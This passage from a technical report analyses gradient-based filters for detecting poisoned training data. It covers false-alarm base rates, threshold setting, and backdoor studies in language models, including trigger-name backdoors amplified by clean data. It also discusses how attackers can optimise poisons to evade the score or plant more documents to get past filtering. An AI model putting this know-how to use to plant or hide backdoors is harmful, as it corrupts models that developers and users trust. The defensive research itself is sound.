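The stability score would also have to beat simpler scores computed from the unperturbed gradient alone, such as its length, its angle to a clean reference and its distance from its nearest neighbours. An experiment could compute all of these scores on the same poisoned samples and check whether adding the stability score to the simpler ones raises the AUROC. It should also report recall for effective poisons separately.

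## False alarms, rare poisons and attackers who know the test

The stability test requires clean samples to be consistently stable, not just stable on average. If 500 of 50,000 training samples are poisoned and 1% of the clean samples are unstable, there are about as many unstable clean samples as poisoned ones. The test's usefulness therefore depends on the least stable few percent of clean samples.

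### Clean samples with unstable gradients

Garg and colleagues in effect ran the test on unpoisoned data, using their input-curvature score. Most samples scored low, but a long tail scored high. In Fashion-MNIST, the tail included uncommon handbags, trousers photographed on a model who was also wearing a shirt, and dark clothes with little contrast. A defender who discarded the least stable samples would lose many of these, and the final model would probably get worse at recognising similar items.

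The score also detects wrong labels, which is useful for cleaning data but causes false alarms when looking for poison. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for finding wrong labels was 0.97 when 1% of labels were wrong and 0.93 when 10% were. A poisoned sample would have to be more unstable than a typical mislabelled one to stand out.

Theory also suggests that some clean samples will have unstable gradients. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* proves an upper limit on how much a model memorises a sample. The limit depends on the input curvature and on how private the training procedure is, meaning how little the finished model depends on any one sample. If the privacy term is small, a model can strongly memorise a sample only where the loss curves sharply. A model has to memorise rare and mislabelled samples because nothing else in the data helps it predict their labels.

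These results concern how far the gradient moves, but its direction may also be unstable for harmless samples. *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports that the gradient directions that would strengthen a model's prediction are fairly consistent around inputs similar to the training data and disorganised around inputs unlike it. If a defender trains the scoring model on a small trusted set, any clean sample of a kind missing from that set might therefore look unstable.

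### Variance across checkpoints

Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, rank samples by a related quantity called VoG. They save $K$ checkpoints during training and compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel at every checkpoint. If $S_t$ is that derivative at checkpoint $t$ and $\mu$ is its average over the checkpoints, a pixel's score is

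$$\text{VoG}_p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(S_t - \mu)^2$$

They average this over the image and then standardise it within each class.

The stability test changes the input and keeps the weights fixed, while VoG does the opposite. For small changes, the same mixed derivative determines both how a parameter gradient responds to the input and how an input gradient responds to the weights. But the CIFAR checkpoints were ten passes apart, which is too far for the small-change approximation, and VoG uses the class score instead of the loss.

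Images with high VoG tended to have cluttered backgrounds, odd camera angles or partly hidden objects. Late in training, networks misclassified these images more often than others, but over the first three passes they had lower error rates. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues observed in *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* that networks learn heavily memorised samples later than others. If a network learns a simple trigger early, it may for a time have fitted the poisons but not the difficult clean images, and the clean images' gradients may then be less settled than those of the poisons.

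VoG is much worse than input curvature at finding wrong labels. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels and trained the network until it fitted all of them. On CIFAR-10, the mean score was 0.85 for shuffled samples and 0.62 for the others, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.54. The difference is statistically significant, but with 50,000 samples even a small one would be. If both groups followed normal distributions, the AUROC would be only about 0.60, so a defender can't assume that a significant difference between clean and poisoned samples is large enough to filter by.

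### Harmful samples without an attacker

A model builder may not consider a false alarm a mistake. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for training samples that make a model worse, whatever the reason. They computed each sample's parameter gradient without perturbing anything, and tried two ways of flagging unusual ones. The first flagged the longest gradients. The second used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and flags points that become separated after only a few splits.

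They tested this on versions of CIFAR-10 with labels from crowd workers. Removing 5% of the training set and retraining raised accuracy from 90.9% to as much as 92.2% with majority-vote labels, and from 82.3% to as much as 84.2% with the worst label for each image. On a similar version of CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 57.4% to as much as 61.4%. Unusual gradients can therefore mark samples worth discarding even though nobody planted them.

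These datasets also show how many mislabelled images a test might flag along with the poisons. About 9% of the majority-vote labels were wrong, or roughly 4,500 images. Suppose an attacker adds 500 poisons, and all the poisons and mislabelled images are unstable, and no other samples are. A test that flagged every unstable sample would have a precision of only 10%. With the worst labels, 40% of which were wrong, precision would be 2.4%. Such low precision is acceptable if the defender only wants a better training set, but not if they want to know whether anyone attacked it.

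The study doesn't show that mislabelled samples have *unstable* parameter gradients. A gradient can be unusually long yet hardly change under perturbation, as in the earlier logistic example, where the model is confidently wrong about a sample.

One of its smaller experiments also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. It used 250 artificial points, 20 of them mislabelled. The gradient methods were 96% to 98% accurate at identifying the mislabelled points, compared with 82% to 90% for competing methods. But a detector that flagged nothing would have been 92% accurate, because 230 of the 250 points were labelled correctly.

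### Setting a threshold

Without verified clean samples, a defender can flag a fixed share of the data, as Chhabra and colleagues do, though they admit that choosing the share is difficult. If the data contains no poisons, every flagged sample is a false alarm.

Another option, used by GradSentry, is to look for two peaks in the scores and put the threshold between them. This works only if the poisons are numerous or score very differently from clean samples. Suppose 1% of samples are poisoned, and the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread and means 2.9 standard deviations apart. The groups are well separated, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the combined distribution has only one peak because the tail of the clean scores hides the poisons' small bump.

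With verified clean samples, the defender can choose a false positive rate directly, as STRIP and RPP do. The hundred samples that RPP uses are enough to set a rough 5% threshold, but at a rate of 0.1% the defender would need at least a thousand to expect even one beyond the threshold. The verified samples also need to include unusual images, such as the uncommon handbags. If the defender verifies only clear, typical images, the threshold will be too strict for the rest of the data. Chhabra and colleagues also tried giving the outlier detector trusted samples as examples of normal gradients, which worked well when the training and validation data came from different distributions.

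*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026; a different group from RPP's) gives a theorem that specifies when a threshold exists for a similar problem. In continual learning, a model learns a series of tasks from data that arrives in batches, and here each batch may contain poisons. The method first sets aside suspicious samples and gives them new labels. It then keeps the relabelled samples whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as a reference gradient $g^*$ for the new label.

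The theorem assumes that every correctly relabelled clean sample has a gradient within distance $\epsilon$ of $g^*$, and that every poisoned sample has one at least $\gamma$ away. If $\gamma > 2\epsilon$, meaning the poison's deviation is more than twice the largest clean variation, then any threshold $\lambda$ on the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) with

$$\frac{2\epsilon^2}{\|g^*\|^2} < \lambda < \frac{\gamma^2}{2\|g^*\|^2}$$

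is supposed to separate the two groups. With $\|g^*\| = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, the threshold could be anywhere between 0.02 and 0.045.

The upper limit is wrong in general. A poisoned gradient that points along $g^*$ but is 1.5 times as long has a deviation of 0.5 and a cosine distance of zero. The theorem therefore holds only if the poisoned gradient differs from $g^*$ in direction, a condition it doesn't include. The condition on clean samples is also strict, because one rare or mislabelled clean sample can make $\epsilon$ so large that no threshold is possible.

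A further problem with treating this as evidence about gradients is that the method uses only the row of the last layer that belongs to the assigned label $y$. The gradient for that row is $(p_y - 1)h$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the label and $h$ is the vector of features. Since $p_y - 1$ is negative for both the sample and the reference, it cancels out of the cosine, leaving only the similarity of their features. Lin, Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend comparing the gradient score with the cosine between the same features. They also report one ablation in which leaving out the step hardly changed accuracy and another in which adding it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 90.7%.

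The condition could be restated for the stability test, with $\epsilon$ as the largest change in any clean gradient under perturbation and $\gamma$ as the smallest change in any poisoned one. If the score measures the change itself, $\gamma > \epsilon$ would be enough to separate poisoned samples from clean ones. But the theorem would then assume that every poisoned gradient changes more than every clean one, which is what the defender wants to find out.

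### The base rate

Suppose 500 of 50,000 training samples are poisoned and the test works well, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 450 poisoned samples and 2,475 clean ones, so its precision is about 15%. Someone inspecting the flagged samples would look at more than five clean ones for every poisoned one.

Poisoned samples can be far rarer in the training data of language models. In the SUDO experiment by Souly and colleagues at Anthropic and its partner institutes (2025), about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, regardless of the amount of clean text. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Anthropic considers this unrealistic because larger models train on more text, so the same percentage would require an implausible number of poisoned documents.

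If the number of poisons stays constant, precision falls as the corpus grows. In a corpus of 100 million documents with 250 poisons, the same test would flag 225 poisons and about 5 million clean documents. About one in 22,000 flagged documents would be a poison. A stricter threshold raises precision but reduces recall. The table shows this trade-off for the normally distributed scores described above, which give 90% recall at a 5% false positive rate.

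| False positive rate | Recall | Precision, 500 poisons in 50,000 | Precision, 250 poisons in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 15% | 0.0045% |
| 1% | 73% | 42% | 0.018% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 81% | 0.11% |

If the test caught 90% of poisoned documents, it could flag only about two clean documents per million before false alarms outnumbered the poisons it caught. Setting a threshold so accurately would take a huge number of verified clean documents.

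Precision matters less if the developer deletes flagged documents without inspecting them. A developer might accept losing 5% of a corpus, provided that the lost text isn't all of one kind, such as a rare language. The test would leave 25 of the 250 poisons, which may be too few for a backdoor. But an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 2,500 documents, still only one in 40,000 documents in the corpus, and about 250 would get through.

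### Attackers who know the score

An attacker who uses an optimiser can give it the second goal of keeping the poison's stability score within the range of clean samples. Nobody appears to have tested whether evading a gradient stability test this way would make the attack much weaker. Clean samples with unstable gradients help the attacker, because a threshold loose enough to accept them also lets poisons pass with a wider range of scores.

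Keeping the exact perturbations secret may not help much. Attackers could optimise poisons over random noise, as they already do over random crops and flips. But they need a model whose gradients resemble the scoring model's, and the large differences seen earlier between scoring models may make that difficult.

Defence papers offer little evidence about attackers who know the test. GradSentry kept its 100% recall in its own adaptive test, but it doesn't perturb the input. Lin, Ye and colleagues tried three attacks, two of them designed to survive continual learning. All three used fixed triggers and wrong labels, and none was designed to avoid the gradient score. In the near-clone regime of one kernel model, a strong attack can hide from a curvature detector, but that is a theoretical result about a different score.

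An attacker can also gain an advantage by choosing an easy target, without changing the poison. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran gradient matching against 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the 900 combinations of photograph and class succeeded in all eight trials, and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

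They could predict much of this difference from clean training alone. Attacks succeeded 94% of the time on average against images whose predictions kept changing across training runs and checkpoints, but as little as 47% of the time, for some target classes, against images that the model classified steadily. These are unmodified test images, so their unsteadiness doesn't reveal which training samples are poisoned. But a benchmark for filters should take it into account, because removing some of the poisons might stop an attack on a steady target but not on an unsteady one, and an average over random targets would hide the difference.

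### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues showed in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that a poison's effect can depend on the clean data around it. So far, this report has described a poison as something harmful in itself that a good enough score might find.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and asked it to continue lists of numbers. Every request came from a user called Michael, and the replies contained only numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists, made without the German instruction and for users with other names or no name, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. It still answered everyone else in English.

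Longer training doesn't explain this effect. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The effect depended on the trigger and disappeared when the names were removed from the data.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a small regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model could associate German with either. The penalty that keeps it close to its original weights favours the task, because the task is a larger feature than a single name and needs a smaller adjustment. An ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, so no German appears. Clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. For $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when a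 prompt contains the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $a$ and $c$ set how strongly the penalty acts on the task and the trigger, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. With $a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$ and $q = 1$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean ones gives 0.76. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness to 72% isn't evidence for the model. The formula also fails to explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

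The effect also occurs outside hidden signals in numbers. In an image experiment, the researchers put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. They also trained the network on correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch always worked well on new digits from 0 to 4, but on the other four digits it produced a 7 only 9.8% of the time. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised that rate to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 clean examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. In a third experiment, clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

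All the language experiments fine-tuned small models, mostly by training a small set of added weights, so the effect may be different in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues also measured behaviour, not gradients. But the result limits any score computed one sample at a time on a fixed model, such as the pretrained models that the language-model filters use. A poisoned list creates a backdoor only when the clean lists are present, but it gets the same score either way, so the filter has to flag it in both cases or in neither.

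A scoring model trained on the whole mixture could avoid this limitation, because the clean data would affect its weights and so its gradients. A defender who checks each source separately wouldn't get this benefit, and would need to score everything again after combining the sources, even if the new data was clean. Recall would still have to be high. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the German backdoor from about 500 poisoned ones, and a filter with 90% recall would miss 500 of 5,000 poisoned lists.
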